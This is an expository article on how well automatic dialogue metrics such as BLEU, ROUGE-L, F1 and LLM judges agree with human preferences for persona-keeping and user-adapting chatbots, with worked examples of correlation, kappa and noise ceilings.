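# Whether automatic dialogue metrics can track human preferences for personalised conversational systems

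## Personalised dialogue, automatic metrics and human judgments

A personalised dialogue system is a conversational program that either keeps to an assigned persona or adapts its replies to what it knows about the user. A persona is a short description of a person, usually a few sentences on their work, family, tastes and habits. Asking people to judge whether each change improves such a system is slow and expensive, so developers use automatic metrics, which score a reply or a whole conversation without a human judge. These scores are useful only if they rise and fall with people's opinions of the replies. Whether they do so for personalised systems is still disputed, partly because "personalised" can mean either of the two things above, and "people's opinions" can also mean several things.

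### Two meanings of "personalised"

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by whether the persona belongs to the model or the user. In role-playing, the model speaks as a given character, while in personalisation it fits its answers to the user's background and past behaviour. One product can do both, as when a companion app with a fixed character also remembers its user's birthday.

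Much of the work on maintaining a persona goes back to PersonaChat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* because the chatbots of the time had no stable personality and fell back on answers like "I don't know". Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as a character who loves the beach, has a father with a car dealership and is on a diet. Other workers rewrote every persona in different words ("I like basketball" became "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan") so that a model could not succeed by matching vocabulary. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona to play, and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other, which produced 10,907 conversations and 162,064 utterances. ConvAI2, a public chatbot competition, also used the dataset, and *Recent Trends in Personalized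 Dialogue Generation* (2024) lists it among the first and most widely used in the area. Later datasets build on the same idea, including MSC, which follows the same pair of speakers over four or five sessions.

Workers in PersonaChat play characters instead of speaking as themselves, which does no harm if the aim is a chatbot that stays in character. The dataset is much less useful for studying how to adapt to a partner. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could pick the real next line out of twenty candidates when given no persona, their own character's persona or the partner's. Their strongest model without a persona succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 51% for the version given its own character's persona and 29% for the version given only the partner's. Their explanation was that most speakers talk about themselves. *Partner Matters!* (2021) notes that most studies up to then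 had used only the speaker's own persona.

User-adapting assistants work from facts about the real person who will read the reply. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources: profiles (age, occupation, location), documents the user has written, and behaviour such as searches and clicks. Commercial assistants now do this on a large scale. ChatGPT gained a list of saved memories in April 2024 and, a year later, a background process that compiles notes from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version in June 2026, sets three goals for memory: carrying useful context forward, respecting stated preferences and staying up to date. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search.

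Evidence about a chatbot that keeps a consistent persona may not hold for an assistant that adapts to its user, because not everyone who can judge the first can judge the second. Anyone reading the transcript can see that "I have a dog" contradicts "I have no pets", but Xu and colleagues say that only the target user can accurately judge whether a travel plan suits them.

The two kinds of system also differ in what counts as success. A persona-keeping chatbot is supposed to show its persona, whereas an assistant that brings up what it knows about the user may annoy them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without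 it in 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. When the instruction pushed the model to use personal context wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A metric that gives credit for every profile fact in a reply might therefore be reasonable for persona-keeping chatbots but poor for assistants.

Some studies combine the stability of the assistant's persona and its knowledge of the user in one score. In *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026), a language model rates "consistency" from 1 to 5, and the definition covers both. A system that keeps a steady character but forgets the user's allergies could get the same score of 3 as one that remembers the user but has an unstable persona.

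### Why developers want automatic metrics

Four kinds of automatic metric are in use. An overlap metric counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer, which a person wrote for the same point in the conversation. A reference-free metric is a trained model that scores a reply using only the conversation. An LLM judge is a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that a developer prompts to rate replies or choose between them. A reward model learns from human choices to score replies, typically so that developers can train another model to get higher scores.

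All four are attractive for practical reasons. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) calls automatic metrics cheaper, faster, more consistent and easier to reproduce than human evaluation. A team choosing among dozens of training settings cannot recruit a fresh panel for each, and the same annotator may score differently depending on mood. The workshop's participants still wanted metrics to supplement human evaluation, not replace it, because they thought metrics were far less accurate. Repeatability does not guarantee accuracy, since a metric can return the same wrong score every time. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) adds that most reference-free methods score one turn against a fixed history, so they miss how the conversation would have continued.

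### How people judge a conversation

The simplest form of human judgment is a rating. After chatting with a bot, workers in the PersonaChat study scored its fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "OK". A known weakness of ratings is that people use the same scale differently, and their scoring drifts over time.

Many researchers therefore ask people to choose between two replies. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick a reply at every turn, answering the question "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" The memory study used a graded version with five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Systems can be ranked by how often each one is preferred over many pairs. Finch, Finch and Choi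 (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, used a simpler task, asking annotators to mark whether each chatbot turn shows a given behaviour, such as contradicting itself or ignoring what the user just said. A system's score is the share of its turns that show the behaviour.

Human judgments also depend on whether people rate single turns or whole conversations. Rating single turns reveals small differences but can miss a bot's repetition, since each turn may look fine on its own. Rating the whole conversation catches repetition, though psychological research suggests that the beginning and end will influence the rating most.

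Human judgments may also depend on who makes them. Finch and colleagues had 46 undergraduates hold 400 conversations with four chatbots and rate them, then paid other people to read and label the same conversations. Smith and colleagues warn that readers may find it harder to rate a conversation they took no part in. But in Smith's live chats, as in PersonaChat, even the workers who take part play a persona somebody else wrote, so they can tell whether the bot was pleasant to talk to but have no stake in whether it remembered anything true about them. A judgment is the user's own only if the system personalised the reply for the person judging it, and anyone else is an outside annotator. Neither users nor outside annotators are perfectly consistent, which limits how well any metric can agree with them.

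### Measuring agreement

Suppose each reply has a score x from a metric and a score y from people. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs fall on a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The value runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If people score five replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the metric gives them 1, 2, 3, 4, 20, then r is 0.80, because the last score lies far off the line through the other four.

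Spearman correlation uses only the order. It replaces each score by its rank and, when there are no ties, works out as

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a reply's two ranks and n the number of replies. In the example above the order is perfect, so ρ is 1. If the metric swapped the two lowest replies, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would be 0.90.

Neither number shows whether the scores themselves match. Take a metric that scores every reply one point too high:

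| Reply | People | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 |

Both correlations equal 1, but every metric score differs from the human score. These errors don't affect the ranking of the five replies, but they matter a great deal if the developer ships only replies that score 4 or more, because D would pass on its metric score and fail on its human score. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, reports the average absolute error alongside the correlations. In this example, that error is one point.

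With choices between two replies, the natural measure is accuracy:

accuracy = pairs where the metric picks the reply that people picked / all pairs

An accuracy means little without the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer:

majority baseline = pairs with the most common answer / all pairs

If users prefer the reply without memory in 60 of 100 pairs, a program that always answers "without memory" scores 60% without reading the replies, and a metric that scores 62% is right on only two more pairs. A metric that must choose one reply also cannot be right about ties. In the memory study, 148 of 821 usable judgments were ties, and the researchers tested their automatic judges on just the 291 pairs where the user had called one reply much better, so the resulting accuracy applies only to clear cases.

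Cohen's kappa builds the correction for chance into the number. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the standard formula,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. To get pₑ, one multiplies the two raters' rates of using each label and adds up the products. Suppose people call 90 of 100 replies acceptable, the metric also calls 90 acceptable, and the two match on 82. Chance alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0 despite 82% agreement. For the five replies in the table, treating each score as a label, κ is −0.25, slightly worse than chance.

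Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 LLM judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of multi-turn questions, and finds that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.48, which implies chance agreement of about 71%. The paper attributes the gap between raw agreement and κ to balanced labels, but two evenly used labels give chance agreement of only 50%, and reaching 71% requires uneven use. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first screen, at 0.80 or above, and then computes κ between the judge and each human annotator.

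### Agreement with whom, about what, and at which level

A claim that a metric "agrees with humans" leaves out most of what a reader needs, including which humans. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used a single LLM judge to score 1,600 machine-written summaries that two panels had already rated. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Carelessness among the crowdworkers is an unlikely explanation, because their pooled ratings were reliable. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, so the two panels apparently valued different things. The study used summaries rather than conversations, and both panels were outside annotators, so it does not measure how annotators' judgments differ from users'. It does show that two groups of people can each rate consistently and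 still disagree widely about the same texts.

Whether a metric tracks human judgments also depends on the quality being judged. In the PersonaChat study, adding persona text raised the best model's next-line accuracy from 35% to 51%, but its effect on human ratings was mixed. Average consistency rose from 3.36 to 3.44, a gap too small to mean much with 100 conversations per model and a spread of about 1.3 points. Engagingness fell from 3.88 to 3.50. The clearest gain was in recognition. Workers shown two personas picked the bot's real one 81% of the time, against 59% for the model without a persona. A metric that tracked next-line accuracy would therefore have matched human judgments of the character's identity but not of its engagingness.

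The last choice is whether to measure agreement between a metric and people on individual replies (item level) or on the ranking of whole systems by average score (system level). Item-level agreement matters when a metric selects the reply a user will see, and system-level agreement matters when a team decides which model to release. Averaging cancels random errors but keeps any error that favours one system, such as a bias towards long replies when one system is wordier. A metric can therefore do well at either level and poorly at the other. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021), BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference answer by meaning, had the highest item-level correlation on one dataset but did poorly at system level. GRADE, which uses no reference answer, had a lower item-level correlation there but came close to the best at system level. *Judging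 the Judges* (2025) found something similar in web search, where language models replaced the people who judge whether documents are relevant. Most of the models ranked the search systems in nearly the same order as the human assessors did, but their agreement with the assessors on individual documents, measured by κ, varied widely. System-level correlation also needs enough systems to be informative, because with only two, any metric that scores them differently will correlate with human judgments at exactly 1 or −1.

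## How reliable human preferences are as a standard

A user may rate the same reply 4 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, and no single score can match both ratings. This inconsistency limits how closely any metric can agree with users, and that limit is called the noise ceiling. A metric that predicts 70% of users' choices could improve a lot if the ceiling is 95%, but very little if it is 72%.

### The ceiling on correlations

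For ratings, the ceiling comes from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the metric)

The true correlation between a metric and human ratings is the one that would appear if neither contained random error. Reliability is the correlation to expect between two sets of scores collected in the same way for the same replies. It is 1 if repeating the scoring changes nothing and 0 if the scores are pure chance. An overlap metric returns the same score every time, so its reliability is 1. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, an overlap metric with a perfect true correlation would correlate with them at √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71, and one with a true correlation of 0.8 would show only 0.57. An LLM judge whose scores vary from run to run, with a reliability of 0.9,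 could not get above 0.67 against the same ratings.

The limit also applies when researchers compare two groups of people, such as outside annotators and users, because both sets of ratings contain error. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?* gives an example using attractiveness ratings. If each set has a reliability of 0.73, the highest observable correlation between them is 0.73.

Collecting more ratings per reply raises the ceiling on a metric's correlation with human ratings, but collecting ratings for more replies does not. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, explain why using psychological tests of attention. In their example, with a realistic amount of noise, a true correlation of 0.78 between two tests appeared as 0.33. Testing more people makes the estimate more precise but leaves it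 just as low, while giving each person more trials raises it. In dialogue evaluation, replies correspond to people and ratings to trials.

Averaging n ratings per reply raises their reliability from R to nR / (1 + (n − 1)R). Four ratings with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 0.8, which raises the ceiling on a metric's correlation with the ratings from 0.71 to 0.89. The effect is larger when single ratings are very noisy. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe places looked in images, one rating had a reliability of only 0.138. The ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.74 with all the ratings collected. The paper's model reached a correlation of 0.26, about 35% of the higher ceiling.

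Dividing a metric's correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true value gives unstable results when reliability is low. When Rouder and colleagues simulated tests with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Reporting the ceiling next to the uncorrected figure is safer.

### The ceiling on choices

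The most direct evidence on how reliable people's preferences are when they judge personalised assistants comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of answers written with and without users' memories. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the pairs (68.0%). Where they had first called one answer "much better", they repeated the choice 73.9% of the time.

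These percentages are not themselves the ceiling. Suppose a user has a stable preference in each pair, and each vote departs from it by chance with probability e. Two votes match if both follow the preference or both depart from it:

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Repeat agreement of 68.0% means that e(1 − e) is 0.16, so e, the chance that a recorded vote is a slip, is 0.20. A perfect metric, which always picks the answer the user prefers, would therefore match 1 − e of the votes, or 80%. For the strong preferences, repeat agreement of 73.9% gives an e of about 0.15 and a ceiling of about 85%. Repeat agreement is lower than the ceiling because it compares two noisy votes, while testing a metric compares one noisy vote with a consistent answer.

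By the same reasoning, noise lowers the score of a good metric. If e is 0.20, a metric that finds the stable preference 90% of the time scores only 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its trained model, which predicted 72.8% of the strong choices, as approaching the users' consistency of 73.9%. Against a ceiling of 85%, however, the model is still 12 points short.

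However, the calculation assumes that chance affects every pair equally. At the opposite extreme, users would have firm preferences in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest. Repeat agreement would still be 68% (0.36 + 0.64/2), but a perfect metric would also score 68%, because it could match the random choices only half the time. Repeat agreement is therefore the lower limit for the ceiling, which lies between 68% and 80% for all choices and between 74% and 85% for strong ones.

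Some human judgments look random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to near-identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The text was identical in 44 of the 136 pairs, and the researchers judged that in 25 of those the content gave no basis for a preference.

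Few choices were repeated, which adds further uncertainty. The table gives 95% intervals for repeat agreement and for the ceiling that would apply if chance affected every pair equally.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Interval | Ceiling | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–75% | 71% | 50–85% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 85% | 72–91% |
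| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 80% | 68–87% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the choices as independent although only ten people made them. The researchers also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, and people's choices may be less stable when the replies differ less, as everyday replies do.

Larger studies outside dialogue give similar figures. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the comparison was difficult. That rate corresponds to e, so the 15% to 20% inferred from the memory study is at the upper end of the range. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023),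 in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, for qualities such as offensiveness and sentiment. They chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. The workers matched their own labels 74.2% of the time, and the most consistent worker reached 81.5%, so the result is not due to a few careless people. The researchers found only 56 papers that reported whether annotators agreed with themselves, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

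### Inconsistency and differences of taste

Most published figures on human agreement compare different people, so for personalised dialogue they combine inconsistency within one user with differences in taste between users. If a user prefers one answer today and the other a few days later, no metric can predict the change. But when two users consistently prefer different answers, a personalised assistant is meant to serve both tastes.

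Suppose six of ten users always prefer a short answer to a question and the other four always prefer a detailed one. Two users picked at random would agree only 47% of the time, although each is consistent. A metric that predicts the majority's choice would be right for six of the users, and one that takes account of each user's preference could be right for all ten. An evaluator who mistook the disagreement for noise would conclude that no metric could do well.

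Averaging hides disagreement between individuals. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, split its human judgments into random halves and found that the averaged preferences matched at 0.975 and 0.966. An average can be this reproducible even when many individuals disagree with it, and the paper warns that these numbers are not a ceiling on human performance. The usual ceiling for averaged ratings has a related problem. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning using brain data, calculates this ceiling with a model that treats raters as interchangeable, so any lasting difference between them counts as error. That suited its design, in which a different random group rated each item, but it would set the ceiling too low for an assistant that adapts to its user, because a metric with information about the user could exceed it.

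Averaging can also make a metric look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found that when people disagree on many items, a metric can match the majority label at least as well as people match one another. On items where people agree, the same metrics agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. A claim that an LLM judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other may therefore only reflect a large share of items on which people disagree.

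Averaging annotators' ratings does less harm when they are judging whether a chatbot kept to its assigned persona. Any reader can check that, so disagreement between annotators is mostly error, and adding more annotators helps reduce it.

To distinguish inconsistency from lasting differences in taste, researchers have to ask the same people twice. If annotators shared the same opinions and differed only by chance, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. In Abercrombie and colleagues' data, they agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with themselves 74.2%, so lasting differences between people account for only about 7.5 points of the disagreement and inconsistency for the rest. Lasting differences can also outweigh inconsistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people who rated how similar two AI answers were gave stable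 ratings when the same pair came back later in reversed order, but agreed with each other less about meaning than about form.

It is harder to tell whether an individual text is subjective or ambiguous. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that when annotators disagree about a text, it is subjective if each annotator gives the same label on a second pass and ambiguous if they don't. But when two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels showed no significant relation to the measured agreement. The experts barely agreed with each other on some tasks.

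Annotators can disagree consistently because they interpret a question differently, not because their tastes differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, so repeating the question cannot reveal the misunderstanding, and the question needs to be clearer. Averaging doesn't always cancel out inconsistent answers. When people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale.

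People may also change their answers after thinking them over. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. If a user tires of long answers after a month, a good metric should follow the new preference. Asking the same question again after a long gap therefore measures changes in preference as well as noise.

### How the method changes the preference

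The preferences people report also depend on how researchers ask. Smith and colleagues used five methods to compare BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three closely related models. The table shows how often BlenderBot won when workers judged which bot they would rather talk to.

| How workers judged | Against the same model, free to reply briefly | Against a smaller model | Against a model without dialogue training |
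|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Chose between two finished conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Chose between two conversations the bots held with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marked each reply of a single bot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rated a single bot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Some of these figures come from fewer than 70 conversations, so the spread in the middle column may be chance. The gaps of almost 30 points in the other two columns are less likely to be. The researchers suggest that workers notice length when they see two replies or conversations side by side, and notice nonsense most while chatting. A metric that rewards long replies would therefore look accurate when compared with side-by-side choices, but much less accurate when compared with ratings of one bot at a time.

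The study ranks methods by sensitivity, or how clearly they separate the bots. Because the researchers expected BlenderBot to be the best, they counted a larger win for it as a better result. A method that exaggerated workers' preference for length would therefore also have scored well. Ratings of single bots varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to test all four bots at the same time.

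Human preferences also depend on whether annotators can call two answers equal. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator chose a tie while the other picked an answer. When both annotators picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average κ of 0.68. Forcing a choice would turn many of those ties into guesses and lower the ceiling on how closely a metric can match human preferences.

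Higher agreement does not always mean better judgments. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowdworkers rate chatbot replies, and showed some of them a reference reply already scored 100. When workers rated readability and coherence on one screen, the reference raised the average score from 59 to 73 and the reliability of the readability ratings from 0.74 to 0.92. Those ratings would give a higher noise ceiling, although the workers may only have drifted towards the score of 100. The reference text may also have helped them judge, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects because it always showed the text and the score together.

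People's preferences depend even on how text appears on the screen. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) tracked identical AI answers that some visitors saw appear gradually and others saw all at once. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. A metric based only on the text gives both versions the same score, so it cannot match both results.

Asking people for their reasons does not expose these influences. Visitors who voted against the answers that appeared at once called them incomplete, superficial or incorrect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI replies, then secretly presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. They did not object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many justified a choice they had not made. Wu did not ask them to choose again, so the result casts more doubt on their explanations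 than on their choices.

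## Metrics that compare a reply with a reference answer

Noise in human judgments limits how closely any metric can match them, but overlap metrics, the oldest kind, fall far short of that limit. Research on personalised dialogue commonly uses BLEU from machine translation, ROUGE-L from summarisation and word F1 from question answering. In those fields the source text restricts what a good answer can contain, but a conversation allows many different good replies.

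### How the metrics count

Suppose a chatbot's persona includes "I'm a museum tour guide", and its partner asks what it does for work. The reference answer is "I work as a tour guide at the museum" (nine words). The chatbot replies, "The museum pays me to work as a tour guide" (ten words). A person would probably find the two answers equally good.

Word F1 ignores the order of the words. The two texts share seven words (the, museum, work, as, a, tour, guide), so

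precision = shared words / words in the reply = 7/10

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer = 7/9

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.74

Versions of F1 differ slightly. The one in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test, drops punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", which lowers this reply's score to 0.67.

ROUGE-L, which Lin proposed in *ROUGE* for scoring summaries, also depends on word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Here the sequence is "work as a tour guide", which has five words. It leaves out "the museum", which comes before those words in the reply and after them in the reference answer. Precision is 5/10, recall is 5/9, and combining them as in F1 gives 0.53. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". Word F1 gives 0.75 to both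 "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", but ROUGE-L gives the reversed sentence only 0.50.

BLEU counts runs of neighbouring words, usually up to four words long, and takes the share of the reply's runs that also occur in the reference answer:

| Length of run | Runs in the reply | Also in the reference answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 2 words | 9 | 5 | 0.56 |
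| 3 words | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 4 words | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The four shares p multiply to 1/24, whose fourth root is 0.45. The brevity penalty stops very short replies from scoring well. It is 1 if the reply is at least as long as the reference answer, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference answer and the reply. A six-word reply to this question would lose 39% of its score. If a reply shares no run of four words with the reference answer, the product is 0, so many programs replace the zeros with small values, which is called smoothing.

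The same good reply therefore scores 0.74, 0.53 or 0.45, depending on the metric. Most papers multiply these figures by 100.

### Why open conversation breaks the assumption

All three metrics assume that a good reply shares words with the reference answer. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives a counterexample. One friend suggests seeing a movie, and the reference answer turns the idea down in favour of something active. A reply that welcomes the idea and mentions a new film about Turing is just as reasonable, but it shares no words with the reference answer, so its BLEU score is 0. A persona does not narrow the range of good replies much. The museum guide could also say "I show visitors round the exhibits", which has an F1 of 0.27 and, without smoothing, a BLEU of 0.

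Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, wrote two pairs of sentences that show how the metrics can fail in both directions:

| Reference answer | Reply | BLEU | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, I love going to Disney World every year. | No, I love going to Disney World every year. | 89.32 | 88.89 | 88.89 |
| I enjoy visiting Disney World annually. | Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip. | 3.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

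The contradictory reply scores high because only its first word differs from the reference. BLEU counts the comma and the full stop as words, so each sentence has eleven. The shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words are 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, which multiply to 7/11, and the fourth root is 0.8932. A changed word at the start of a sentence breaks only one run of each length, but one in the middle can break four runs of four words. If the reply had kept "Yes" and said "travelling" instead of "going", its BLEU would have been about 70. The metric therefore takes off about 11 points for reversing the answer and about 30 for a harmless synonym. In the suitable reply, the only match is the full stop, and smoothing produces the rest of the 3.09. The sentences are invented, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

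Overlap metrics also treat the reference answer as the best possible reply, which it often isn't. In *USR* (2020), dialogue researchers rated 300 replies to PersonaChat conversations. The original crowdworkers' replies averaged 4.36 out of 5 for overall quality, while replies a person wrote for the study averaged 4.80. For use of the persona, the originals averaged 0.56 out of 1 and the new replies 0.96. The new replies had an advantage because their writers had this kind of rating in mind. Still, when the reference answer leaves out the persona, a chatbot that uses the persona will usually get a lower overlap score.

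Word F1 is also easy to exploit. *USR* reports that a program that always answers with the ten most common tokens in Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations about general topics, gets an F1 of 25.6 on that dataset. The program's reply is always ". i the , that a to it is of", yet it scores 3.6 points higher than a neural model trained to hold these conversations.

When users want different answers to the same question, a single reference answer can suit only some of them. An assistant that always wrote in the style of the reference answer would then score better than one that adapted well to each user. Avoiding this would require a separate reference answer for each user, ideally one the user had written or approved.

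### How well the scores agree with people

Liu and colleagues ran the best-known test of these metrics on dialogue. They took 20 conversations from Twitter, mostly small talk, and 20 from technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They gathered five replies to each conversation: a random line from elsewhere, two that retrieval models picked from existing text, one that a neural model generated, and one that a person wrote. Twenty-five volunteers from their computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two who barely agreed with the others. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the ratings. The number after BLEU is the longest run of words counted.

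| Compared with the volunteers' ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Noise in the ratings cannot explain these results, since the two halves of the volunteers agreed almost perfectly. On Ubuntu, the researchers could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. The modest success on Twitter is also doubtful. When the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the", BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so some of the agreement had come from words that carry little meaning. BLEU also favoured replies about as long as the reference answer. BLEU-2 averaged 0.074 for these replies and 0.042 for the others, while the human ratings of the two groups hardly differed (2.66 and 2.57).

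Comparing meanings instead of words did not solve the problem. The word-vector metric in the table represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and compares the average for the reply with the average for the reference answer. On Twitter it did worse than BLEU-2. Metrics of this kind gave a high score to "i'm just so happy for you" as a reply to someone who said they had never felt more sad, possibly because "happy" has similar numbers to "welcome", which appears in the reference answer. Even a better comparison of meanings would still be limited to one reference answer.

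The study had only 100 replies per dataset, and neither dataset involves personas. *USR* evaluates replies on PersonaChat, a dataset that does. Annotators agreed closely about whether a reply used the persona, with an average correlation of 0.81 between them. Among the existing metrics that compare replies with a reference answer, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1, the best had a correlation of only 0.17 with the annotators' ratings on this question.

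Researchers still report overlap metrics for personalised dialogue. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) lists F1 as one of the contest's three official automatic metrics, and later work on the same dataset has continued to use it. *PsyAgent* (2026) replaces the original personas with psychologically richer ones and reports that, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 on ConvAI2 rose from 0.160 to 0.163 and BLEU from 0.031 to 0.032. Given the correlations above, gains this small give almost no indication of whether people would prefer the new replies.

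*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) gives a clearer sign of what the metrics miss. In one of its tests on PersonaChat, Llama 3.1 received either no persona or the full persona. With the full persona, an automatic score for consistency with it rose from 0.42 to 0.98, and a score for overusing it rose from 0.74 to 0.89. BLEU stayed at 0.041, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.086 to 0.084. The overlap scores therefore reflected neither the greater consistency nor the greater overuse.

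### LAPDOG, a system trained and tested on overlap

A metric's errors matter more when it is used to train a system, because the system learns to produce whatever the metric rewards. *Learning Retrieval Augmentation for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a metric to train LAPDOG, a chatbot that keeps to an assigned persona. Because the personas in ConvAI2 are short, LAPDOG looks up related stories in a collection of 98,161 and adds them to the persona before it writes a reply. For a persona that mentions working on vintage cars, it might find a story about an antique car show.

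Nobody had labelled which stories would help with which persona, so the researchers used overlap metrics as a substitute for labels. They first trained a language model, T5, to reproduce the reference answers. A second model, the retriever, then proposed several stories for a persona, and T5 wrote a reply with the help of each one. The sum of a reply's F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L became the score M of the story behind it, and a formula turned these scores into target weights:

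weight of story i = exp(Mᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(M/τ)

The sum runs over all the proposed stories, and τ controls how much the best story dominates. Training pushed the retriever to rank the stories by these weights, so it learned to rank higher the stories that brought T5's reply closer to one crowdworker's words. Huang and colleagues then tested LAPDOG with the same three metrics. It beat the same model without stories on all of them, though sometimes by very little. With the largest version of T5, BLEU rose from 3.55 to 3.56.

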